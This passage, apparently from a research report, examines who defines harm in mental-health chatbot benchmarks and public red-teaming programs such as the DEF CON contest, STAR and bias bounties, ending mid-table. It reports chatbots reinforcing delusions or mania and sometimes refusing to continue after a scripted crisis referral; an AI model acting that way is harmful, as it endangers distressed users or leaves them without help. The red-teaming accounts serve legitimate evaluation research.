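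### Who wrote the current tests

In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, published one of the broadest tests. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 invented users, who showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours. Transluce defined the behaviours with a working group of over 30 clinical experts from organizations including the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, which counsels people by text message.

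According to Transluce, the effects on people in crisis are well understood for half of the 14 behaviours and less clear for the rest. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for older models such as GPT-4o. But recent models would still help with creative writing when the details suggested it might be about the user's own suicide, which Transluce calls a grey area. A clinician might see such a story as preparation for death, while someone who has written about suicidal feelings to get through them might think refusing to help is the harmful response. There is less clinical evidence about the less clear-cut behaviours, so people with lived experience would probably have more to add there.

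VERA-MH is an automated test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, developed by Spring Health, a mental health company. According to *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the developers wanted to base the test on the expertise of experienced clinicians. After releasing a first version in October 2025, they spent several months collecting comments through surveys and meetings from people with experience of mental health problems or suicidal thoughts, as well as from clinicians, researchers and AI companies, which counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Spring Health's proposal for the test included people with lived experience among those who would give input, but not in the governing body, which would be made up of clinicians, ethicists, researchers and industry experts. In September 2026, Spring Health (2026) invited public comment on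 another VERA-MH rubric, which covers harm from other people.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, contains 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. A language model drafted most of the criteria from clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the draft criteria and added 1,731 of their own. The main text describes no role for service users.

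The exception is *MindBench.ai*, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and the National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI), an American advocacy organization for people with mental illness and their families. MindBench.ai's founders describe it as "grounded in clinical science and lived experience." NAMI's involvement makes lived experience more prominent than in the other three tests, but either the hospital or NAMI could still have the final say over a criterion.

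Clinicians also shaped much of what the simulated users write.

| Test | Criteria | The distressed user's side | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Transluce with over 30 clinical experts | Simulated users, made more realistic with anonymized data about real conversations | AI judges |
| VERA-MH | Spring Health, with outside comments | AI models playing characters that clinicians developed | AI judge, checked against six clinicians |
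| DistressBench | Clinicians and crisis counsellors, mostly revising AI drafts | Clinicians and crisis counsellors | Three AI judges, checked against three clinicians |

According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), fifty licensed clinicians also designed the 300 role plays about suicide in a test by the company Mpathic.

A chatbot could do well in such a test and still misread people who express distress in ways that clinicians seldom hear. Bentley and colleagues had clinicians rate how realistic the simulated users were. The clinicians typically scored the users' way of communicating 3 out of 5 and remarked that the users repeated themselves. People who have been suicidal did not rate the conversations, and they might have noticed other problems.

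### What the AI companies report

OpenAI has consulted clinicians on a larger scale. In October 2025 it described an update to ChatGPT that focused on psychosis or mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. The company says its process starts by mapping out types of potential harm, in an account quoted in Stephen's opinion piece for Irish Tech News. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped with the update, which cut responses that fell short of the company's "desired behavior" by 65% to 80%.

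The value of this improvement depends on what the desired behaviour is. Few people would defend the worst answers about suicide, but emotional reliance is more open to dispute. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot every evening. A psychologist may think this habit keeps him from making friends, while for him it may be the only friendly conversation of the day.

More than 80 licensed mental health experts worked on a later test that covers everyday problems as well as emergencies, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The announcement discusses users' perspectives and the work with experts in separate sections.

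Anthropic and OpenAI also gave Transluce anonymized information about how people discuss mental health with Claude and ChatGPT, so users of both chatbots influenced Transluce's simulations. Studying people's messages in this way is useful for a test, but it doesn't give them a say in which responses count as harmful.

### How far do psychiatrists agree?

A common argument for relying on clinicians is that their judgments vary less from person to person than patients' reactions do. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistent clinicians' judgments are. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 invented messages about problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis, and three psychiatrists rated all 360 responses. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales and discussing practice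 examples, then worked separately, without knowing which model had written each response. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness, the severity of potential harm, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot conveys its limits.

Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or random error. Researchers usually consider an ICC below 0.40 poor. The ICCs for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and those for the two harm factors were 0.161 and 0.186. The ICC over all the ratings was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation reflected differences between the responses.

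The three psychiatrists disagreed most about the most dangerous subjects. On a five-point scale, their ratings of responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts were on average 0.598 points from their mean, compared with 0.461 for responses about ADHD. According to the paper's abstract, disagreement was highest for suicide and self-harm, but in the paper's own data it was marginally higher, at 0.602, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations. The differences between categories are modest, and even the least disputed category had nearly half a point of disagreement.

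Interviews afterwards gave a plausible explanation. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. Expert B gave most weight to empathy and practical next steps, because a person who gets a safe but cold answer may close the chat and not try again. Expert C stressed culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't see, so this expert wanted the chatbot to say that it is an AI and not a professional.

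Expert C's rule accounts for much of the disagreement about boundaries. Few responses contained the reminder C required, so C scored 332 of the 360 at 2. Expert A thought it was enough for a chatbot to suggest professional help and not pretend to be a therapist. Of the 170 responses that A scored 4 on boundaries, C scored 163 at 2. Both experts applied their own standards very consistently, so the disagreement can't be due to carelessness. It also shows a limit of the ICC, which can hardly be high when one rater gives nearly every response the same score.

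Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped. The psychiatrists had already practised together and understood the scales, and to reach agreement one of them would have had to give up a defensible view of good care. Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." This is persuasive about the values involved, but a better rubric could still have removed some of the disagreement. For example, the psychiatrists could have recorded separately whether the chatbot suggested professional help and whether it said that it was an AI. They would probably have agreed on both answers and argued instead about how many points the AI reminder deserves.

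The methods section gives 5 as the best score on every factor, but the results section treats a high score on the two harm factors as meaning more harm, which makes part of the interpretation shaky. Expert C's averages on those factors were 4.73 and 4.78, the highest of the three experts. If 5 means most harmful, C thought the typical response was about as harmful as the scale allows, which is hard to believe of these four models. If 5 means best, C was the most lenient about harm and the strictest about boundaries, so C's outlook was less unified than the paper suggests. The ICC for a single factor is the same under either description, provided that all three psychiatrists read the scale the same way.

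Three raters are enough to prove that trained psychiatrists can disagree this much, but not to show how common such disagreement is. Jafari and colleagues call the result an existence proof. All three raters trained in the United States. Each rated every response only once, so nobody knows how closely each would match their own earlier scores if they rated the responses again. Each of the three outlooks comes from a single psychiatrist, and a fourth might have shared one of them or had a different one.

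### Agreement under a detailed rubric

Other studies have found much better agreement among clinicians. The other statistics in the table also correct for chance, but only the two figures for Krippendorff's alpha are on roughly the same scale as Cohen's kappa.

| Study | Who rated | What they rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | 360 responses on eight five-point scales | 0.15 (Krippendorff's alpha) |
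| Rein and colleagues | Three licensed clinicians | Final replies in 75 conversations, against written yes/no criteria | 0.64 (Cohen's kappa) |
| Rein and colleagues | Clinicians | The safety of each turn in the same conversations | About 0.03 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| Bentley and colleagues | Three of six clinicians per conversation | 90 conversations on five dimensions, using a 30-item form | 0.77 (Krippendorff's alpha) |

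The figure of 0.77 is partly due to the study's conditions, since all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, trained on the rubric together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Rein and colleagues' two results are more informative because both come from the same conversations. Clinicians agreed fairly well on whether a reply met a written criterion, but hardly at all on which turns were unsafe. The kappa paradox may explain some of the difference, if they rarely marked a turn as unsafe. Still, the results are consistent with clinicians agreeing when whoever wrote the rubric has already made the difficult choice for them.

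The reminder that divided Experts A and C is a good example. Under VERA-MH's rules, a chatbot that fails to disclose that it is an AI gets the middle rating, "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". Every conversation in DistressBench has a criterion about disclaimers. Rein and colleagues attribute this to a fixed list of seven dimensions in the instructions for the model that drafted the criteria, and they decline to treat it as a clinical finding. Clinicians could have deleted the criterion, so they bear some responsibility for it too. But their agreement on whether a reply satisfied it was only 0.274, and the median model satisfied it 8.3% of the time. A model can therefore lose points in a clinician-written test over a requirement that came from a template and that clinicians interpret differently.

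Clinicians do provide a more reliable standard in the sense that they can apply a detailed rubric consistently. The disabled annotators in DisaBench agreed with each other less, but they were making a broader judgement, and psychiatrists making broad judgements agreed no more than they did. None of these studies gave service users and clinicians the same rubric. Service users might well apply it just as consistently, and if so, the case for leaving them out would have to rest on what clinicians know about suicide and psychosis.

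### Should a chatbot refer people to a crisis line?

In VERA-MH, the clinicians disagreed most often when rating how well chatbots guided users to human help (34% of the time, compared with 25% overall). Across the whole rubric, the most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst.

The clinical case for referral is strong. A chatbot can't see the person, check on them the next day or take away their pills. It may also be the only place where they have mentioned suicide. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who died after confiding suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Bentley and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT. A company can't have a clinician review each of these conversations,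 so a simple rule to always refer people to a human has obvious advantages.

Service users object that chatbots' referrals to human help can feel scripted. A person describes a crisis and gets a phone number in the same words as everyone else, and sometimes the chatbot then refuses to continue. Jafari and colleagues note that people can experience this as invalidating, and that it may make symptoms worse. Service users also object that many people have already looked for human help. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, 2.7% of whom had used chatbots for this kind of support. Nearly all of these users were also getting help from friends, family or services, and about two-thirds still wanted more. The survey covered support in general, not emergencies, but it suggests that users told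 to "talk to someone you trust" will often have done so already.

The other objection is that a call can lead to forced treatment. In the United States, a crisis line that believes a caller is in immediate danger can send emergency services, sometimes including police, without the caller's consent, and the visit may end in involuntary admission to hospital. Survivors who regard forced treatment as a harm in itself would want a chatbot to mention this when it gives out the number.

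VERA-MH's scoring favors one side of this dispute. A chatbot that fails to give crisis resources when they are needed gets the worst rating, "High Potential for Harm". One that gives them in an overwhelming or poorly targeted way gets the middle rating. The most serious fault determines the rating for each dimension, so a long and sympathetic conversation that omits a needed crisis line still fails on guidance to human care. Most clinicians would rank the two faults this way, because an unnecessary phone number seems far less harmful than a preventable death. Someone whose last call brought the police to their door might see more harm in an unnecessary referral than clinicians do.

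DistressBench is stricter in one respect: its judges score only the final reply in a conversation, because that is the answer the user is left with. A chatbot that gives a crisis line in its first reply and focuses on listening in its last can therefore lose the point unless it repeats the number. VERA-MH, by contrast, marks chatbots down for being repetitive. Clinicians shaped both tests, but the tests would give developers somewhat different incentives.

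The scoring also affects how bad the results look. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one criterion about resources. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in *TIME*, reported that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources. But when Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations that fell short, they found that 94.5% offered some route to human help. If the sample is typical, a model offered no route in about 2% of the conversations where it fully recognized the crisis (5.5% of 35.3%). Most of the other conversations that fell short gave guidance that was incomplete or too general by the clinicians' standard. Some of these may have been reasonable answers to a person who needed something else first.

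Clinicians can reply that a person in crisis is badly placed to judge what will help. Suicidal thinking can convince people that nobody could help them or that others would be better off without them, and someone who intends to die has a reason to dislike anything that might prevent it. This is a good reason not to let the user's reaction in the moment decide whether a response was safe, but a weaker reason to exclude people who were suicidal years ago, recovered, and can look back on what they were offered. They may still be wrong about what helped, since some would have survived whatever anyone said to them, and nobody can ask the people who died. Clinicians' experience is also limited, because they mostly see people who reached a service. They are poor at predicting who will attempt suicide, and Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement did only slightly better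 than chance.

Rewriting the criterion could settle some of the dispute. VERA-MH already rewards chatbots for addressing whatever keeps a person from seeking help, and fear of the police is one such barrier. Service users might ask for a rule requiring the chatbot to offer a crisis line, ask whether anything would make the person reluctant to use it, and keep talking either way. Many clinicians would probably accept that. They would be more divided about requiring the chatbot to warn users that a call could bring the police, because the warning might deter someone from making a call that would have saved their life.

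Researchers could in principle find out whether a warning deters people by following up real users. DistressBench, VERA-MH and Transluce's test all use simulated conversations, so none of them can show whether anyone called, what happened next or whether they were glad of it. Even with good data, the two sides would still have to weigh a rare death against a larger number of frightening and unwanted interventions. Rein and colleagues write that closing the gap may require deciding whose judgement of urgency should govern. They call this "a clinical and product question", which leaves out the person who gets the referral.

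Service users could start by rating the conversations that clinicians have already rated. Jafari and colleagues have released all 360 responses with the psychiatrists' scores. Scale AI is releasing half of the DistressBench conversations and the clinicians' labels for its 75 test cases, and Transluce has published its transcripts. A team led by service users could score the same replies twice, first with the clinicians' rubric and then with its own. If the team agreed with the clinicians when using their rubric, but its own rubric produced a different ranking of the models, the difference would come from the choice of criteria. The team would need more than three raters to avoid the same problem as the psychiatrists' study.

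## How do red-teaming programs involve affected people, and how much do those people decide?

In red teaming, participants try to provoke harmful behaviour with prompts they write themselves, whereas a service-user team that rescored the clinicians' conversations would have to use other people's prompts. Red teamers can therefore test situations that no clinician or engineer thought of. But someone else may still decide whether the model's answer counts as harmful, and the company may not act on what the red teamers find.

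Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people involved in red teaming and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025). They concluded that these events let the public test finished systems but not shape systems still in development. Within that limit, programs differ widely in how much participants decide. The table compares three programs with the usual form of a bias bounty, a contest in which a company invites the public to find biased or offensive outputs.

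| Program | Who took part | Who defined harm | Who judged the findings | Did the developer have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON contest, 2023 | 2,244 people at a hacker convention | The organizers, using a White House document | Seven judges | No stated commitment |
| Google DeepMind's STAR, 2024 | 313 people, recruited for a spread of race and gender | A proprietary safety policy | Members of the targeted group | No stated commitment |
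| Kwanele's workshops | Community members and the chatbot's makers | Participants and makers together | Participants and makers together | No stated commitment, but the makers took part |
| Usual bias bounty | Users and other members of the public | The company | The company | No |

### The DEF CON contest and its successors

In August 2023, leading AI companies gave visitors to DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, access to their language models. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House, called it the first public red-teaming event. SeedAI, one of the nonprofits that organized it, flew in 220 students. Its founder told KQED that people with different backgrounds speak and think differently, and the organizers wanted that variety among the testers. They did not specifically look for people who had experienced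 a particular harm.

*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each contestant had 50 minutes to attempt tasks from a board of 21, and that seven judges scored the submissions. A contestant could earn 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical event and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group. ITPro Today reports success rates of 76% for submissions about faulty math and 45% for those about false legal information. The organizers set the tasks, so these rates don't show what contestants would have chosen to test.

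OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the executive summary of the event's report. The organizers based the exercise on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House document. Staff from Google and Cohere, which both develop language models, wrote the report with Humane Intelligence, one of the organizers, and describe their analysis as independent. The published conversations do not identify which company's model gave each answer, so a contestant who got a model to demean her own group couldn't use them to show which company was responsible. The summary mentions no commitment by the companies to fix what contestants found.

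CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* explains that participants in the 2024 contest instead looked for flaws not already covered by the model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it works. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls this event less flashy and more procedural than the first. The new rule leaves more room for unexpected findings, because a flaw doesn't have to match a task on a board. But the standard still came from the model card rather than from people the model might harm.

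Humane Intelligence has since extended public testing to more specific groups and subjects. Its *Our History & Milestones* lists a 2024 regional exercise with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that focused on cultural bias. Local testers can recognize an insult that an American judge would miss, but they gain little if the judge makes the final decision. UNESCO has published a playbook for organizations that want to test models for gender-based violence. The playbook can help a women's group run its own exercise, but each organizer still has to decide who defines the harm.

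In October 2025, Humane Intelligence opened a bounty on how well videoconferencing platforms serve neurodivergent people. According to its *Programs and services*, entrants chose a design or machine learning track, identified accessibility gaps and proposed improvements. Zoom's *Humane Intelligence* says the company gave a small cash grant to support the winners. Entrants who propose improvements can influence a product more directly than contestants who only score points for finding failures. However, a contest can be about neurodivergent users without letting them write the criteria or choose the winners. In another red-teaming project, DisaBench, disabled contributors could at least veto categories of harm.

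### Raters from the targeted group

Google DeepMind's method gives affected people a larger role in judging. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a model. Each tester tried to make the model break an assigned rule. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group defined by race, gender or both. Two members of that group then rated whether the model had broken the rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken", and gave their reasons.

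Weidinger and colleagues argue that first-hand knowledge of discrimination is a form of expertise, and that members of a group have a more legitimate claim to judge offences against it. They used medical professionals to rate medical conversations for similar reasons. When two members of a group gave ratings at least two points apart, a third member read both sets of reasons and added a rating. DisaBench instead gave its disputed responses to someone without lived experience of disability.

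People outside the targeted group also rated some of the conversations, as a test of whether matching made a difference. Group members judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule 50% of the time, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The paper gives a combined rate of 45% for group members, but for outsiders it gives 30% in the text and 39% in the table. Neither outsider figure fits the separate results, because a combined rate can't be lower than both of the rates that go into it. If the separate rates are right, outsiders' combined rate was about 41%, and the gap was about four percentage points, not the 15 implied by the text. Even that gap is hard to interpret, because only 17% of conversations had raters of both kinds, so group members and outsiders were mostly rating different conversations.

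Belonging to the targeted group may have affected which conversations people flagged more than how many they flagged. Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and more often cited a refusal or disclaimer as a reason to pass a conversation. These observations come from reading a sample of the reasons people gave, so they are only suggestive. Matching the testers to the group they targeted made no significant difference to how often they got the model to break a rule.

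The raters could interpret the rules but not change them. For example, some disagreed about whether a fictional story full of stereotypes "promotes" hatred, and a third rater settled such disputes one conversation at a time. A group that disagreed with the policy on fiction had no way to change it. The team matched only on race and gender, and couldn't recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as it wanted.

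### Writing scenarios with Kwanele

Kwanele South Africa's chatbot, Zuzi, offers legal help and social support to survivors of gender-based violence. An account published by the Mozilla Foundation describes a pair of two-hour online workshops in which participants wrote stories about people who might use it. In the first workshop, participants followed a fictional person called K through five situations and imagined what K would ask, what Zuzi might answer and which answer would help most. The organizers then added an unexpected event to each story, and participants discussed what could go wrong. In the second workshop, participants invented their own characters, tried the scenarios on Zuzi and suggested ways to reduce the risks.

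Participants therefore described a good answer before anyone scored a real one. They raised problems that a rater looking at single responses could easily miss. For instance, if the connection dropped, a survivor might have to retell her story, which could be traumatic. They also worried that users would expect emotional support that a chatbot can't give, and that Zuzi would misread slang or misspellings in languages other than English. Zuzi also answered inconsistently when someone rephrased a question.

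The project turned these concerns into objectives for Kwanele's technical team to monitor once people were using the chatbot. Kwanele's staff led the small-group discussions, so people who could change Zuzi heard the criticism directly. Participants may have been more polite because staff were present. The account omits how many people attended and how many were survivors, so some of the criteria may have come from researchers and staff. Kwanele exists to help these users, so it has a stronger reason to act on their concerns than most developers of general-purpose chatbots do.

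### What queer researchers wanted from bias bounties

Several members of Queer in AI, an organization of queer AI researchers, took part in Twitter's 2021 bias bounty. They were disappointed that the scoring rubric missed common harms to queer people. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop that the organization then held at a 2022 conference on fairness in computing, where nine teams of about three to five people discussed how bounties should work.

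The teams objected to much more than the rubric. Six discussed the risks of taking part, such as being outed by one's own report. Some worried that bounties would neglect harms to small groups if organizers judged severity by how many people were affected. Three teams thought that bounties required too much technical knowledge. Participants also pointed out that a company has legal and financial reasons not to find harm. One team asked whether employers should use algorithms in hiring at all, which can't be answered through a contest to improve a hiring system.

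Participants proposed that coalitions of researchers and affected communities run the bounties, with the power to veto a system entirely. One team suggested that local youth centres look after the data, while technology companies supply tools but have no part in governance. The same team wanted the process to allow for changing ideas about harm to LGBTQ people. Participants didn't reject bounties altogether, and one team liked that they let more people search for harms.

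Dennler and colleagues conclude that bounties can't be effective unless the affected communities own them. Only two of the nine workshop teams discussed ownership, which seems like thin support for such a strong claim. Both were among the three online teams, which started from existing frameworks for scoring harm. The six in-person teams started from the harms of particular AI systems, so the low count may partly reflect the assignment. All the participants were attending an academic conference, and the organizers did not record how many were queer, so their views may differ from those of queer people outside AI research.

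Community ownership would change who defines harm and who judges the findings, but a company could still ignore the results. One online team doubted that community ownership would be enough and asked whether community-owned bounties would reproduce the same power structures.

### When a finding fits no category

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on the red teaming of language models and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Of the rest, 23 adopted a definition from earlier work, 23 gave none, and 18 left the decision about what counts as harm to the model that scored the responses. These groups overlap slightly, and some papers relied on ratings or human annotators instead. The review covers academic papers, so it doesn't show how often public events or companies develop their own definitions.

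When a red-teaming program scores responses with an existing tool, it inherits the tool's definition of harm and can count harmful responses as safe. Wan and colleagues ran eight common scoring methods on 1,040 responses that the first author had also labelled by hand. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 responses that the author considered harmful. Of those 35, 23 answered requests for misinformation, which the tool has no category for. A results table would count them as attacks that the model had resisted. The labels come from one person, so someone else might dispute some of them, but the tool lacks a misinformation category however the responses are labelled.

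A classifier with no category for dangerous advice to disabled users would probably pass the hot-pan answer too. Another common method counts any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so it would treat safe and dangerous cooking instructions alike. That method assumes a harmful request, but the blind cook asked an ordinary question. *Red teaming LLMs as socio-technical practice* similarly found that how practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook context and the particular user.

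The finding may be lost even if a human reviews it. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that a company can't base a policy on a single example. Staff look for more cases and check whether they resemble a harm the company already recognizes. If they don't, someone has to create a new label, which the practitioner called "an excruciatingly long and drawn-out process". This puts small groups at a disadvantage because fewer people are likely to report the same problem. A participant may also never submit an unusual finding, particularly in a timed contest that awards points for other things.

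One option is to leave the instructions open. In a 2022 exercise, the AI company Anthropic asked crowdworkers to use their own judgement about what was harmful. Another practitioner whom Singh and colleagues interviewed defended this approach, saying that telling a worker what to consider harmful "erases their own values". But with open instructions, testers may not check for known harms. A list of known harms prevents this, but testers tend to rely on it even when organizers encourage them to look further.

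Open-ended instructions to red-teamers may not produce broad coverage either. Weidinger and colleagues used software to group conversations from STAR, the Anthropic exercise and DEF CON by topic, then compared them with conversations that real users had flagged for undesirable behaviour. They found that advice and recommendations made up about 30% of the flagged conversations but only 0.4% to 1.3% of each red-teaming set. Users may have flagged many of these answers for being unhelpful rather than harmful, but the gap still suggests that red teams spend little time on the ordinary requests that people complain about.

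Organizers could accept findings outside their list of categories and give affected people the authority to add a category. They could also publish how many findings fit no category, to show outsiders how much the list leaves out. In STAR, testers were able to report that the model had broken a rule other than the one assigned to them, but this helps only if the policy already has a suitable rule.

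### Public events and corporate decisions

Some researchers who observed the DEF CON contest think it is a mistake to judge such events only by whether a company changes its model. They call the participants "experimental publics", temporary groups that form around an organized test of a technology whose effects are uncertain. The idea draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that people affected by a problem have to find one another before they can work out and express their interests.

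This account distinguishes two uses of public feedback. Instrumental feedback helps a developer improve a system, for example by adding a bad answer to a dataset. Deliberative feedback uses the same answer to start a discussion about what people want from AI and who should control it. The DEF CON contest combined the two. SeedAI and Black Tech Street emphasized discussion more at an event in Greenwood, a district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, where participants tested models and explored uses for them in Black life. One participant thought the material was too advanced for beginners.

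Critics reply that participation can make a company look accountable without giving anyone else power over its decisions. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that developers present red teaming as proof of public responsibility and regulators rely on it, while the public knows very little about how it works. Dennler and colleagues warn that bounties can enable "ethics-washing". A student at DEF CON saw value in widening participation but told Singh and colleagues that companies appear to be listening to communities when "they're just harvesting data".

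The evidence for this criticism is mostly a lack of information about what developers changed. Singh and colleagues found that organizations rarely told the outside red-teamers they hired what their work had changed. One tester heard that developers might use the team's prompts to update safety filters, but never learned whether they did. Other practitioners feared that red teaming was becoming "security theater" because developers had no process for acting on the findings. Some companies may have made changes without announcing them, but participants can't tell which ones did.

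It is also unclear whether these events make the public trust AI companies more. A cybersecurity practitioner told Singh and colleagues that contestants learn how easily they can get a model to say whatever they like, and may decide not to trust it. If that is common, a contest could give a company good publicity while making participants more sceptical. Their scepticism would affect the company's decisions only if they had some way to act on it.

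A company could give participants more influence without handing over control. It could promise in advance to answer every confirmed finding by a set date, stating what it changed or why it changed nothing, much as the UN committee on disability rights expects governments to do. Delaying publication makes sense for some security flaws, because attackers could use them before the company has a fix, but that reason seldom applies to a stereotype or bad cooking advice.

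Communities can also test models without an invitation. But Singh and colleagues note that US law doesn't protect people who do this in good faith, so a company may suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service. A community would also have to pay for the work itself or find a funder, but it could write its own criteria and name the company responsible for each failure, which the DEF CON data doesn't allow. Companies respond to the prospect of embarrassment. One practitioner said that fear of public failures in the first week after a launch drives much of the investment in testing before release.

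## Who can speak for a group, and what does taking part cost them?

A community that tests models independently of companies still has to choose who writes the criteria. Whoever it picks will have had only some of the group's experiences. Philosophers and sociologists have long asked how much such a person's word should count.

### Why experience might give authority

Standpoint theory, which feminist scholars began developing in the 1970s, holds that what people can easily know depends on their position in society. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, cites a textbook version with three claims: knowledge is socially situated, marginalized people have some advantages in gaining some kinds of knowledge, and research ought to reflect both facts. The second claim is limited by the word "some", so it does not imply that a blind person is right about everything to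 do with blindness.

*AI From the Margins (AIM)* relies on the work of the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who wrote about the "outsider-within", a person who spends time inside an institution that never fully admits her. Her examples included Black women who worked as servants in white households and saw things about those families that the families didn't see themselves.

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker uses the term "hermeneutical injustice" for cases where people can't make sense of an important part of their lives, or explain it to others, because people like them have had little part in shaping the concepts everyone uses. Her best-known case is Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no name for what had happened, gave "personal" reasons and was refused.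 Women who met to discuss cases like hers then came up with the term "sexual harassment".

Jenkins and colleagues apply the idea to questionnaires. If people with psychosis have no part in writing them, they can't contribute to the shared understanding of their own condition. The same applies to a harm rubric, since raters can record only the harms it has categories for. Before somebody proposed the category "digital strain" for DisaBench, a dyslexic user worn out by a chatbot's answer could have complained only that it was long.

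Standpoint theorists don't think suffering teaches people these things automatically. Táíwò cites the philosopher Briana Toole, who argues that a social position only puts someone in a position to know, and that gaining the advantage takes deliberate effort. Wood needed the other women, and American ex-patients noticed a pattern in their treatment only after they began meeting without professionals. An evaluation team may therefore learn more from ten disabled people who have discussed their experiences with each other than from fifty who each fill in a form alone.

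### Táíwò's objection to deference

Táíwò accepts standpoint theory but objects to how people use it. During a phone call, a journalist named Helen offered him a story she had decided not to write because she didn't know what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was also a professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood she had in mind. His parents had entered the United States under a law that favoured skilled workers, and their advantages helped him get into advanced classes at school and eventually a university post. He writes that without those advantages, he and Helen probably wouldn't have been on the phone.

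Táíwò argues that the people worst affected by an injustice are more likely to be in prison, out of work or without internet access, so they seldom take part in decisions. Those who do take part tend to differ from the rest of their group in exactly the ways that matter. If everyone defers to them, the group's most advantaged members end up setting its agenda, which he calls "elite capture".

Disabled people whom a software company can easily reach will usually have a job, a good internet connection and some confidence in meetings. They might write excellent criteria for advice about workplace accommodations but overlook someone who lives in an institution and shares a tablet with other residents.

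Táíwò grants that the person others defer to may well know more than anyone else in the room, so a company can't cite him in favour of a rubric written only by engineers. He objects to treating deference as enough. Deference also gives the people who defer an excuse. A team that adopts whatever its one disabled adviser recommends hasn't checked the recommendation, and it can blame the adviser if the rubric turns out badly.

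He also doubts that hardship makes people wise. He calls pain "a poor teacher" and writes that trauma can lead people to overstate what is at stake in a conflict. He says this part of the essay rests more on conviction than on argument.

### What people can and can't know from living through something

Táíwò's example of a better approach comes from Flint, Michigan, which switched its water supply to the Flint River in 2014. Within a month residents reported discoloured tap water with an alarming smell, while the state's environmental agency insisted the water was safe. Residents found scientists with laboratories, handed out sampling kits to neighbours and proved the agency wrong. According to Táíwò, the agency had kept its lead figures within the federal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples.

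The residents knew something was wrong before any official admitted it. But nobody can see, smell or taste lead in water, so a family whose water ran clear could have been drinking lead without complaint. People can underestimate harm to themselves as well as overestimate it. For example, a person whose chatbot has spent weeks agreeing with a delusion may describe those conversations as the best help they ever had.

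It is easier to say how far someone's authority extends if the questions are kept apart.

| Question about a chatbot's answer | What the affected person can tell a team | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Was it humiliating, frightening or exhausting? | Nearly everything, in their own case | How many others would react that way |
| Did it injure someone or make an illness worse? | What happened, and in what order | Whether it would have happened anyway |
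| What should the chatbot do instead? | Whether they could use the alternative, and would accept it | Whether it works, and what it does to other users |

In the dispute over crisis lines, someone whom police took to hospital knows what that was like, and no clinician can correct them on it. But they don't know from that experience how often calls end that way or how many deaths the calls prevent. A psychiatrist who has read the studies may know more about both, but has no special authority over how much fear is worth accepting for each life saved. That is a question about values, and the people who would bear the fear should have a say in it even if they know nothing a psychiatrist doesn't.

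Kahn and Kohli want each kind of expert to answer only the questions they are well placed to answer, but leave open who decides which questions those are. Whoever decides has a good deal of power over the answers, because a company can label a decision "technical" and remove it from discussion.

### Ways of choosing people

Evaluation teams and health researchers have found people by several routes, each of which misses somebody.

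| Route | Main attraction | Who tends to be missing | Who can hold the participants to account |
|---|---|---|---|
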